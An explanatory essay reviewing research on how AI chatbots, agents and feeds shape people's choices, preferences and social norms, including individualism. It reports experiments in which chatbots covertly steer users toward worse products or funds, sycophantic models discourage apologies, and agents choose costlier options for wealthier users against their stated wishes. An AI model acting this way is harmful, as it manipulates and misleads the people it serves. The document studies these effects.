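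The hidden aim multiplied the odds that people would prefer a worse option by roughly five to eight. The share of people who preferred one grew by a smaller factor. For example, if 20% would have done so anyway, the odds are 1 to 4, and multiplying them by five gives 5 to 4, or about 56%. The share rose by up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for personal problems. Adding the psychological tactics did not reliably increase the effect.

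Most people still called the steering chatbots helpful. Among people choosing products, 86.8% said this of the chatbot with only a hidden aim and 78.9% of the one that also used tactics, compared with 97.5% for the honest one. Without being prompted, 13.2% of those using the chatbot with only a hidden aim and 28.9% of those using the one with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive.

Anyone who came to prefer a product that didn't exist must have had a false belief about it, so at least some of the change was in beliefs. Most participants presumably still wanted a good tracker at a fair price. The change is harder to classify in someone who came to favour venting after a quarrel, because they might have thought it would work better or just found it more appealing. The ratings also can't show whether any change would have lasted. At the end, the researchers told everyone which options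 were best. This was the right way to treat participants, but it removed the influence that the researchers would have needed to track.

The honest chatbot also changed people's preferences. After talking to it, 31.7% of those choosing products switched to the best one, compared with about 5% of those who talked to either of the other chatbots. Influence can therefore help people get what they already want.

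People's wants more clearly stayed the same in an experiment described in Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026). About 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When a chatbot was instructed to promote the worse fund, the share who chose the better one fell from 64% to 34%. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their answer made no difference. Hardly anyone choosing an investment wants less money, so the chatbot changed people's choices without changing their aim.

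Expertise doesn't necessarily protect people either. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal analysis an AI agent to help them analyse data and recommend a policy. At each of four analytical decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The specialists chose the option it favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices. They may have been convinced by the agent or may just have deferred to it. The experiment measured their choices on only one task, so it doesn't show which methods they would favour afterwards.

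AI advice can also weaken people's existing leanings. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people and 30 kinds of decision. On average, advice from a language model moved people away from the option they had first favoured. Most of the experts surveyed had not predicted this. The model was sycophantic, offering more points in favour of people's initial view, but the information it gave generally outweighed this. A more sycophantic version moved people less. Participants did not prefer more sycophancy, whereas those in Hall and Hart's study liked an agreeable chatbot more. This experiment, too, measured choices rather than wants, and better information could have changed people's choices without changing what they wanted.

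### Asking a chatbot to decide

People may also be changing how they make decisions. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) examines how often people ask chatbots to settle personal questions that have no agreed answer. For each of four tasks, it separates requests for a verdict, which it calls oracle use, from requests for help in reaching one.

| Task | Asking for a verdict | Asking for help |
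|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: is my sister angry with me? | Contextualizer: what else might her message mean? |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: was I rude to her? | Deliberator: how might other people see it? |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: should I visit her? | Strategist: what are my options? |
| Expressing oneself | Ghost-writer: write her an apology | Editor: make my apology shorter |

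A language model sorted 68,000 prompts from two public collections into these categories. Two people who checked a sample agreed with it 72% and 74% of the time. Most prompts were about something else, such as coding or fiction. When people asked about someone's feelings or about right and wrong, they wanted a verdict more than 90% of the time, compared with about 45% when they asked what to do.

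In the larger public collection, which runs from April 2023 to May 2024, the share of requests for a verdict did not change significantly. The evidence of a rise comes from 52 people who let the researchers analyse their chat histories, which contained 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Among personal questions, a given person's odds of asking for a verdict rose by 40% a year. Someone who asked for a verdict in half of their personal questions one year would do so in about 58% the next.

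Requests for a verdict stayed roughly flat as a share of people's messages to chatbots, partly because people asked chatbots to write personal messages for them less often. But the total number of messages people sent to chatbots doubled each year, so the number of requests for a verdict more than doubled annually.

These figures measure what people ask, which is a kind of choice. Someone who asks for more verdicts may want good decisions as much as ever and think that newer models give better advice, or they may have lost the wish to decide for themselves. Cheng and colleagues also analysed a three-week trial in which 1,015 people talked to a chatbot that flattered them, challenged them or did neither. Requests for a verdict made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the one that did neither. The chatbot's manner affected how people used it,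 but the trend over the three weeks did not differ between the groups. If the flattering or challenging chatbot had gradually made people more dependent, we might expect its gap with the third chatbot to have grown.

The 52 donors' reactions are better evidence of what they wanted. Only 12 had correctly named their most common kind of request before they saw the analysis. On seeing it, 35 expressed surprise, and one "felt a little gross" about asking the AI what to do so often. Nineteen said they intended to ask for fewer verdicts. Twenty-three said they used AI more overall than they would like, 25 said the amount was about right, and 4 wanted to use it more.

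The 19 seem to have had a meta-preference for making up their own minds, although their requests often suggested otherwise. A system that learned only from those requests would have learned to give them more verdicts. But seeing a chart of how often they asked to be told what to think might have embarrassed them into promising to change, and nobody checked whether they did. The donors were also fairly heavy users who were willing to share their histories, so they may not be typical.

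People's choices also depended on the question they were asked. Cheng and colleagues retrained some models to give fewer verdicts and showed 198 people pairs of answers from before and after the retraining. People chose the retrained model's answer 46% of the time when asked which they preferred, and 53% of the time when asked which would help them develop their own interpretation. The 53% is too close to half to show a real preference for the retrained model's answers, but the difference between the two results is unlikely to be chance. Ratings collected with the first question would therefore reward verdicts more than ratings collected with the second.

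### Towards the popular choice

If AI influences choices, it matters whether it pushes everyone the same way. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid et al., 2025) compared people's choices with those of AI agents acting for them. It began with old Facebook data from 1,000 Americans. For each person, a model repeatedly chose between two pages the person already followed. The researchers compared its choices with a random pick from each pair, so any systematic difference had to come from the model.

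The model favoured popular pages. The effect was small, at 0.21 standard deviations for a model that knew nothing about the person and 0.08 for one that had a profile of them. But the personalised model narrowed the range of topics more, by 0.31 standard deviations compared with 0.21. The researchers measured this range with a formula called normalised entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ k

Here pᵢ is the share of selections in category i, and k is the number of categories. If someone picks twelve pages from four categories, three from each, H is 1. If nine come from one category and one from each of the others, H falls to about 0.60.

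In a second study, 348 people each picked 10 to 15 films, books and podcasts from lists of 150, and AI agents picked from the same lists. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the agents' selections differed from people's.

| | Agent with no information about the person | Personalised agent |
|---|---|---|
| How unusual the items were | −2.20 | +0.74 |
| Spread across genres | +0.29 | No clear difference |
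| Variety of content | +0.29 | −0.18 |

The generic agent chose items that were far more popular than those people chose, which supports the worry about conventional choices. The personalised agent chose less popular items than people did, but kept each person to a narrower range of content. So AI can make different people's choices more alike or narrow one person's choices, depending on what information the agent has about them. In CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why* (June 2026), Matz attributes the pull towards popular options to the way language models predict what is most likely to come next. That explanation fits the generic agent better than the personalised one.

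Neither study measured a change in anyone's wants. The researchers also tested letting people choose for themselves while ChatGPT only reordered the lists, and the reordering hardly affected what people picked. Delegating a choice therefore made much more difference than receiving a suggestion. A person who spent years watching whatever an agent picked might come to share its tastes, but neither study tested exposure that long.

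Choices can also converge because explaining one's tastes takes effort. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) presents a mathematical model in which users decide how much to tell an AI system about what they want. People with average tastes accept the default result. People with unusual tastes explain more, but still end up with something closer to the average than they would like. Suppose Ana wants a letter with a formality of 2 out of 10, Ben wants 8, and the system's default is 5. If each stops after correcting half the difference between the default and what they want, they send letters at 3.5 and 6.5. Their letters differ by 3 points instead of 6, even though their preferences haven't changed.

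AI may have a similar effect on cultural styles. Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) found that AI suggestions make people's writing more uniform and more Western, with fewer cultural nuances. But people may accept a suggested phrase just to finish sooner, so a Western-sounding text is weak evidence that its author has acquired Western tastes.

Suggestions can affect opinions as well as wording. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes experiments published in *Science Advances* in which people wrote using biased autocomplete. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, more than 2,500 people took part, and their views on issues such as the death penalty and fracking moved towards the bias in the suggestions. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them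 about it afterwards did not prevent this. Attitudes to fracking are closer to wants than word choices are, but they also depend on beliefs about what fracking does, so the suggestions could have changed either people's wants or their beliefs.

### Feeds and political opinions

Researchers have studied feeds for longer than chatbots, and some of the largest experiments on feeds found little change in opinion. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four recommendations. Some participants were given three recommendations that took the same side as the video they had just seen, while others were given an even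 split. In the fourth experiment, participants watched a fixed sequence of videos, which for some became steadily more extreme.

The recommendations changed what people watched and how long they stayed, but had no substantial effect on their views about the two policies, their hostility towards the other party or their trust in the media. Liu and colleagues also mention a longer experiment with over 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

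With so many participants, a large immediate effect on most people would have been hard to miss. But each viewing session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small, vulnerable groups. The first video also had some effect on political moderates.

A longer experiment on X did find a change. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, they report that people who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They also became 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalty and hostility towards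 the other party did not change significantly.

Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect in the opposite direction. This seems to be partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. Of all these studies, this one comes closest to showing a lasting change, since people's political priorities are partly a matter of what they want. But people were still receiving the activists' posts, and to test whether the priorities would have lasted without them, the researchers would have had to reset the list of accounts people followed as well as the feed.

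### Why lasting change is hard to show

The result from X also means that taking a system away can be a poor test of its effects. If a feed has changed someone permanently, switching it off will not change them back, so the experiment will find no effect. The trial in which ChatGPT users gave up AI for two weeks has the same problem. It could detect effects that fade quickly, such as slightly more loneliness, but would miss a want that years of use had created.

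It is hard to find people unaffected by AI to compare with users. Cheng and colleagues put the number of people who use conversational AI at over a billion a month, and those who avoid it probably differ in other ways. Non-users also read text that chatbots helped to write and have friends who take chatbots' advice. Comparing people with their past selves doesn't solve the problem, because tastes change as people grow older, move house or have children. The systems change too, so a person who uses a chatbot differently in 2026 may be responding to a better chatbot.

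Clicks are also a poor measure of changes in what people want, because people can click only on what a system shows them. Liu and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which tastes influence recommendations and recommendations influence later tastes. Suppose Priya always watches half of the running videos she sees and a quarter of the others. If 20 out of 100 videos in her feed are about running, she watches 10 of those and 20 others, so running makes up a third of her viewing. If the feed raises the 20 to 60, she watches 30 running videos and 10 others, so running makes up three quarters. Her viewing record makes it look as if she has become much keener on running, although she is no more likely to watch any given running video than before.

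A convincing study would have to avoid all these problems, and it could start with a harmless taste. Researchers could randomly assign people to music assistants that lean slightly towards jazz, lean slightly towards folk or have no lean. Before starting, everyone would choose albums to keep from a fixed catalogue, without any AI. After a year, the researchers would remove the assistants and delete any playlists they had made. Six months later, everyone would choose again from a new catalogue, with the same accurate information about each album so that differences in belief mattered less. The lasting effect of the jazz assistant would be

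(J₂ − J₀) − (N₂ − N₀)

where J₀ and J₂ are the average liking for jazz in that group before the study and six months after the assistants had gone, and N₀ and N₂ are the same averages in the group whose assistant had no lean. If liking for jazz rose from 40 to 50 in the first group and from 40 to 46 in the second, the lasting effect would be 4 points, because 6 of the 10 would have happened anyway. The researchers could also ask people whether they were glad of the change.

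Such a study would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between two groups, researchers would need about 1,570 people in each group to complete the final survey. If only 28% did so, as in Anthropic's study of Claude users, each group would have to start with about 5,600. Even a lasting effect on people's taste for jazz would not prove that AI can change how much they want children or a career, and researchers could hardly try to alter those desires on purpose.

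### Teachers, friends and advertisers

People have always got their wants from others. Teachers persuade pupils to love poetry, friends get each other into climbing, and advertisers spend fortunes making people want things. So AI's influence on what people want can't be a sufficient objection to it. A pupil who still reads poetry at sixty has undergone the kind of lasting change that the music study would test for, and few people would call it harm.

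This reply is right about influence in general, but AI differs from these older influences in several ways, one of which is that a very large number of people consult the same few systems. In Herdagdelen and colleagues' experiment, a coin flip decided which way the agent leaned, so the leans roughly cancelled out across the group. If all the specialists had used an agent with the same lean and followed it just as often, 86% of their decisions would have gone one way. Friends and colleagues also influence each other, but they don't all lean in the same direction.

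A personal agent may know a great deal about its user, whereas a television advertisement can't adapt to each viewer, and viewers can usually tell what it is for. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Mireshghallah, 2026) reports 325,000 tests of 13 agents that chose flights, health insurance or graduate programmes for imaginary users. Without being told to, eight of the agents systematically picked more expensive options for wealthier users than for poorer users who made the same request. Some did so even when the user had asked for the cheapest option. Blocking access to financial details removed most of the difference. The tests involved no real customers, so they show only that an agent can use personal information against a person's stated wishes.

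Cheng and colleagues add that older oracles, such as coin tosses, left people room to work out what they wanted. Someone who is disappointed when a coin lands on heads learns that they were hoping for tails. A chatbot's answer is specific and confident, and may already echo the user's leanings, so the user has less reason to stop and think. Chatbots are also always available, and training on approval can reward them for influencing people.

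These differences do not make every AI influence bad. Franklin and colleagues distinguish permissible changes in preference from manipulation, partly by whether people can understand how the change came about. They accept learning and deliberate work on one's own character, but not subliminal techniques. By that standard, if Priya asks an AI coach to get her interested in running, it may openly try to do so, just as a human coach may. A chatbot that secretly earned points for selling her the wrong tracker would not meet the standard, and neither would a shop assistant on a secret commission.

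## Whether environments tailored to each person make societies more individualist

Priya can agree to let an AI coach get her interested in running, but she can't agree for the other members of her running club. If she asks the coach everything she used to ask them, the club may become less worthwhile even for people who never opened the app. Some researchers expect AI systems that adapt to each user to make whole societies more individualist, with social norms that put personal choice and self-reliance further ahead of obligations to a group. Testing this requires a measure of individualism and a record of how it was changing before chatbots existed.

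### The trend before chatbots

Psychologists measure individualism by what people do and what they say they value. In *Global Increases in Individualism* (2017), Henri Santos, Michael Varnum and Igor Grossmann used both kinds of data, covering 78 countries and 51 years. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Individualistic Practices and Values Increasing Around the World*, they measured practices by household size, divorce rates and the share of people living alone. They measured values by how much people cared about friends compared with family, whether people thought children should learn to be independent, and how far they treated self-expression as a national goal.

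By these measures, individualism has risen by about 12% worldwide since 1960. Practices became notably more individualist in 34 of 41 countries, and values in 39 of 53. Values moved substantially the other way in five countries, including China, despite its economic growth. Economic development, particularly growth in white-collar jobs, education and household income, predicted the rise better than anything else the researchers examined. Varnum and Grossmann had found something similar in the United States by studying word use in books, baby names and family structure. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Increasing Individualism in US Linked with Rise of White-Collar Jobs*, social class was the only factor that consistently changed before individualism did.

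These measures are only indirect evidence of norms. A widow may live alone and talk to her sister every day, and a new divorce law can raise the divorce rate without changing what people think they owe a spouse. Survey answers about values are more direct evidence, but they depend on how people in each country understand the questions.

### From networks of people to assistants

People once got most of their help and company from family, friends and neighbours. In 2001 the sociologist Barry Wellman described how the internet was loosening these groups. Each person could keep up with scattered contacts and decide whom to turn to for what. Wellman called this networked individualism. In *AI Individualism* (2025), Petter Bae Brandtzaeg and colleagues in Norway predict that people will get more of their information, practical help and comfort from AI systems and depend less on other people.

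They think AI may partly replace weak ties, meaning acquaintances rather than close friends and family. Someone with a question about a lease might once have phoned a former colleague who knew property law. Now a chatbot can answer at any hour, and the two may have no reason to speak that year.

AI individualism is mainly a claim about whom people depend on, not about what they think they owe each other, and the two could move in opposite directions. If chatbots replaced acquaintances and some friends while people kept relying on their parents, a survey that measures individualism by comparing the importance of friends and family might show it falling.

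In *I wanted it to feel more personal*, Skjuve, Larsen and colleagues, including Brandtzaeg (2026), surveyed 169 people in Britain and the United States who had customised an AI system in a lasting way, for example by giving ChatGPT standing instructions. Of the participants, 83% wanted more useful practical help and 40% wanted emotional support or companionship. One was glad to have somewhere to discuss upsetting things without distressing family and friends. Another made the AI less friendly to feel more in control.

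Many participants felt that customising the AI gave them autonomy and ownership. Skjuve and colleagues worry that some of this is "pseudo-autonomy", an illusion of control over a system whose limits the company sets. One participant had tried, without much success, to stop an AI from agreeing with everything and from ending its answers with offers of more help.

People don't always use customisation to surround themselves with agreement, since 19% wanted an AI that would challenge them. But someone who designs their own critic can also switch it off, while criticism from a relative, such as a sister, is harder to avoid.

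The survey can't show how common any of this is, because it included only people who were certain they had customised an AI in a lasting way. About four in five of those who began it did not qualify. Skjuve and colleagues also did not examine whether customising an AI led participants to rely less on other people.

### Asking a chatbot instead of a person

AI could make people more self-reliant by replacing small favours. If someone asks a chatbot for recipes instead of phoning an aunt, they talk to her less, and she has fewer chances to ask for something in return. After years of this, asking relatives for help may start to seem like an imposition, and people may expect each other to manage alone.

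A trial by Zhao and colleagues tests the early steps. They had ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The fourteen-day group felt slightly less lonely and had more contact with people in person. The table compares how much the two groups changed, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Effect of fourteen days without AI, compared with one |
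|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 |
| Contact with people in person | +0.18 |
| Sense of social support | +0.10 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14* |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13* |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05* |

These effects are small. If in-person contact follows a bell curve, a rise of 0.18 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. But the difference in time spent socialising grew over the fortnight, so the effect might have been larger in a longer trial. Giving up AI had no significant effect on people's emotional state or general psychological wellbeing.

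Two weeks after the trial, the fourteen-day group also felt more competent and autonomous than the one-day group, by 0.18 standard deviations on each measure. Skjuve and colleagues' participants felt more autonomous because they had shaped an AI system, so people can apparently feel more autonomous either from having a tailored assistant or from managing without one.

Participants' own accounts only partly support the idea that AI replaces small favours. When the researchers asked the fourteen-day group how their social lives had changed, about 42% of the answers reported little or no change, and 7.7% described turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. A larger share (18.8%) described seeking more interaction in general, and 9.2% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions, so some of the extra contact may have come from spending less time on a device.

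The groups also had different dropout rates. About 86% of the fourteen-day group completed the final survey of the trial period, compared with 74% of the one-day group. The researchers adjusted for this, but the adjustment assumes they could account for the differences between those who left and those who stayed.

The trial took AI away from individuals while their friends and colleagues kept it. It can't show what would happen if a whole town stopped using chatbots, or how the friends and colleagues felt about getting more questions.

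Reuters' *Young Europeans turn to AI chatbots for emotional support, survey shows* describes a survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25, in which 51% said it was easy to discuss personal problems with a chatbot, compared with 68% for friends and 61% for parents. These answers are fairly reassuring about close relationships, but they provide much less evidence about acquaintances, whom Brandtzaeg and colleagues think AI is more likely to replace.

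### Less practice at compromise

People who share a kitchen have to put up with each other's habits and listen to each other talk about their day. Using a chatbot requires neither, so people may get less practice at compromise if they spend more time with chatbots. They might then find other people more demanding and be more tempted to avoid them.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, tested part of this idea with a chatbot that affirmed users' views. In one experiment, 592 people discussed a personal problem with this chatbot or a neutral one. Those who used the affirming chatbot expected to need more effort (by 0.18 standard deviations) to make a friend, partner or relative understand the problem. They also felt more strongly that they had talked about it enough.

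A longer experiment included 1,364 people, most of whom talked to a chatbot over three weeks. Those who talked to an affirming chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who talked to a neutral one. The affirming group didn't spend significantly less time with other people or feel significantly less understood by them. But the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points, while the gap in the affirming group was only 0.13 points. Friends and family may have seemed less satisfying to the affirming group because the chatbot made them feel almost as well understood.

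Participants in these experiments did not have to compromise with anyone, so it is still a guess that people would lose skill or patience. In another experiment, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with an affirming chatbot did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more or consider that person's perspective less.

AI could also give people more practice in dealing with others. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) says that it may relieve social anxiety and help people who lack social skills, but also reports growing evidence that sustained use can damage those skills. Someone who rehearses asking a flatmate to do the washing-up may be more likely to ask. Researchers could test which effect is larger by assigning people different assistants for several months and then having them settle a real disagreement, such as how to divide a sum of money.

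### Being told you were right

Quarrels often end when somebody apologises. If someone asks a chatbot who was to blame and it says they behaved reasonably, they may wait for the other person to apologise first.

Chatbots tend to take the user's side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave eleven AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault. On average, the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases.

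Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with an AI model that was either sycophantic or not. Sycophantic replies made people less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their behaviour. Willingness fell by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and by 10% in the real ones. In a 2025 version of the paper, Cheng and colleagues reported that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and that person's perspective less often, which may be one reason for the effect.

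The effect was about the same when the researchers told people that a human had written the reply. A friend who always takes someone's side could therefore do similar damage, but across all the researchers' tests, AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

One person's apology can be enough to start mending a quarrel, so the effect of sycophantic advice on relationships depends partly on whether both people consult a chatbot. Suppose two flatmates each have a 50% chance of apologising, independently of each other. The chance that at least one apologises is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. If sycophantic advice makes one of them 10% less likely to apologise, the chance falls to 1 − 0.55 × 0.5 = 72.5%. If both get such advice, it falls to 1 − 0.55 × 0.55, or about 70%. If the advice made each of them 28% less likely to apologise, it would fall to about 59%.

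The experiments measured what people said they were willing to do, so the effect on actual apologies could be smaller. Being less willing to apologise can also be an improvement. Someone whose partner blames them for everything may need to hear that they did nothing wrong. But this reasoning doesn't apply to the imagined disputes, because the researchers chose ones in which most people thought the participant's side was at fault.

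People may choose this kind of AI for themselves. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one affirming, one neutral and one challenging, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the affirming one. Those who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Advice that favours going one's own way

Even a chatbot that doesn't flatter its users could encourage individualism through its advice. A young man in Lagos might ask whether to take a job abroad against his parents' wishes, and the answer might give his career more weight than most of his neighbours would. If millions of people followed similar advice, local expectations could change.

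In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave three AI models ten personal dilemmas, adapted for users from ten countries. Two other language models scored the 840 answers from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Jeripity Venkata then compared each score with the country's average answer to a related question in the World Values Survey, converted to the same scale. For example, India's average on the question used for women's careers after marriage was 2.08, so advice that scored 3.9 would be 1.82 points more individualist.

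On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points. Among topics, it was largest for women's careers after marriage and for arranged marriage. On whether to challenge a manager, the advice was slightly more deferential than the survey answers. Advice to Japanese users was also less individualist than Japanese survey answers, by 0.43 points, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes in the training data.

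These figures depend on treating a score for advice and an average survey answer as points on the same scale. If a model gave everyone identical advice that scored 3.5, the gap would be +1.5 in a country with a survey score of 2 and −0.5 in one with a score of 4. Japan had the highest survey score of the ten, so this could explain part of its unusual result.

Brandtzaeg suspects that American training data affects users' values. In AlphaGalileo's *We All Become Partners with AI, Whether We Want to or Not*, he estimates that as little as 0.1% of the data in models like ChatGPT is Norwegian. But *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) found that models from the United States, Europe and China all leaned towards self-expression on a standard test of cultural values, even Chinese models trained heavily on Chinese text. It attributes this less to the training data than to the test,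 which consists of ten questions in English.

Neither audit tracked whether users took the advice or adopted the values behind it. If they did, they could become both more alike and more individualist, because people everywhere would be getting similar encouragement to act independently.

### When everyone's choice leaves everyone worse off

Even if each person likes their tailored assistant, they may all dislike what happens when everyone has one. Suppose Priya's running club has ten members, and an AI coach is worth 3 points to anyone who uses it. Each member who switches to the coach stops giving the others advice and company, which takes 0.5 points from each of the other nine. If everyone switches, each member ends up with 3 − 9 × 0.5 = −1.5 points, compared with 0 if the coach did not exist. But a member who refuses to switch when everyone else does is even worse off, at −4.5.

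More generally, if a club has n members, the coach is worth g to its user and each user costs every other member c, then switching always makes a member better off by g, whatever the others do. When everyone switches, each ends up with

g − (n − 1)c

which is negative if the total cost from the other members is greater than g.

An economist might ask Priya for the least money she would accept to give up the coach while the others kept it. She would name a sum worth 3 to her, and the economist would record a benefit. If the economist instead asked about abolishing the coach for the whole club, she would pay a sum worth up to 1.5 to her to have it abolished.

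In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues found this pattern with TikTok and Instagram. They ran experiments with college students, who had financial incentives to answer accurately. The students gained from both platforms by the standard measure of consumer welfare, which takes other people's use as given. The estimated effect on welfare became negative once the researchers accounted for the harm people can suffer from not using a popular platform, such as social exclusion. They also report that large shares of active users would have preferred each platform not to exist.

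A desire theorist can explain what has gone wrong. The students want to use the platform if their friends are on it, but many would rather that nobody used it, and the second preference goes unmet. A system that learns from each student's behaviour will learn only the first preference, because no student can act on the second by themselves. Making the system better at serving each user separately won't solve this.

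The study was about social media, so AI assistants may not have the same effect. A student who stays off Instagram may miss invitations, whereas someone who avoids chatbots may notice only that colleagues ask them fewer questions. Researchers could test this by asking people how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone they know to give up AI assistants.

### A universe for each person

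In *Personal Universes* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposes giving each person a separate simulated universe, customised to satisfy that person's values. This extreme form of tailoring would avoid the need to combine different people's values, which he considers the hardest part of aligning an AI system with many people. Nobody would have to compromise, and he describes the result as somewhere "virtually everyone can be happy".

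Yampolskiy makes an exception for anyone who wants other people's values to be satisfied less well. Some kinder desires would also be hard to satisfy. A father may want his adult son to visit because the son wants to see him. If the real son prefers to stay in his own universe, a simulated son who visits will not satisfy that desire. The two could visit each other, but they would again have to compromise on whose universe to use and what happens in it.

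A hedonist might think a convincing copy of the son good enough if the father enjoyed the visit. A desire theorist would have to treat the father like the deceived businessman, who only seems to have his family's love. Someone who counts friendship as an objective good would worry about everyone in such a universe, including people who had stopped wanting real company.

Personal universes would make individualism hard to measure. A census would count everybody as living alone, even people who chose a simulated crowded village where they had duties to all their neighbours. Their sense of obligation might be strong, but no real person would benefit from it. Yampolskiy accepts that the proposal leaves philosophical and social problems unsolved, including how to protect the real world in which the computers run.

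### Why more individualism might be a gain

More individualism is not necessarily a loss. It can lead people to neglect their parents, but it can also help a woman keep a job that her husband's family wants her to give up. Jeripity Venkata measures advice against average local opinion, but that average includes the views of people who benefit from women staying at home and of women who have adapted to having no alternative. A chatbot that matched the average more closely would give an Indian woman less support for her career than a German woman, because more of the Indian woman's neighbours disapprove. She may have asked a chatbot because she already knew what her family thought.

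Depending on other people can also be a burden. In *More Than Just Access* (2026), blind and partially sighted people described using AI for tasks that had once required help from friends, relatives or bystanders. They associated this with independence and being less of a burden on others. It also let them save requests to people for when they really needed them. They still preferred human help with high-stakes matters such as medical or financial information.

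Weaker obligations to a group might also allow people to care more about outsiders. An essay published by WBGO (2018), an American public radio station, discusses whether a more individualist world could be more altruistic. A reader commenting on the Association for Psychological Science's article thinks it could, because individualists care about people in general whereas collectivists favour their own group. This may be true of donations to strangers, but donations are little help to someone who needs practical support, such as a lift home from hospital.

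Sen's distinction between fasting and starving applies to people who ask chatbots for help. Someone who could ask a friend but prefers to ask a chatbot has gained an option. Their chat history might look the same as that of someone who has lost an option, and asks a chatbot because they no longer have anyone else to ask.

### Whether anyone has measured a change in norms

No study appears to have measured a change in norms across a whole society and traced it to AI. The experiments measured loneliness, satisfaction, expectations and intentions in individuals over a few weeks at most. The comparison of 78 countries covers whole societies, but its data end in 2011.

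A change caused by AI would be hard to detect so soon. A rise of 12% over 51 years is about 0.2% a year, or 0.7% over three years. If AI had doubled the rate, the three-year rise would be about 1.3%, and sampling error in a survey could easily hide the difference.

Comparing countries that use AI heavily with those that don't would also not be enough to show that AI makes societies more individualist. White-collar jobs, education and income all predict rising individualism, and they probably also predict how much people use AI. A country with many office workers could therefore have both heavy AI use and rising individualism even if AI had no effect on its norms.

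Researchers would do better to study places where access to AI changed for an unrelated reason, such as a government blocking the main chatbots for several years. They could ask people there and in similar places whether someone who refuses to help a cousin move house has done anything wrong. They should also ask people how they think their neighbours would answer, because norms depend partly on what people expect of each other. Members of a running club might all still believe in waiting for the slowest runner, but stop doing it because each assumes the others no longer care.
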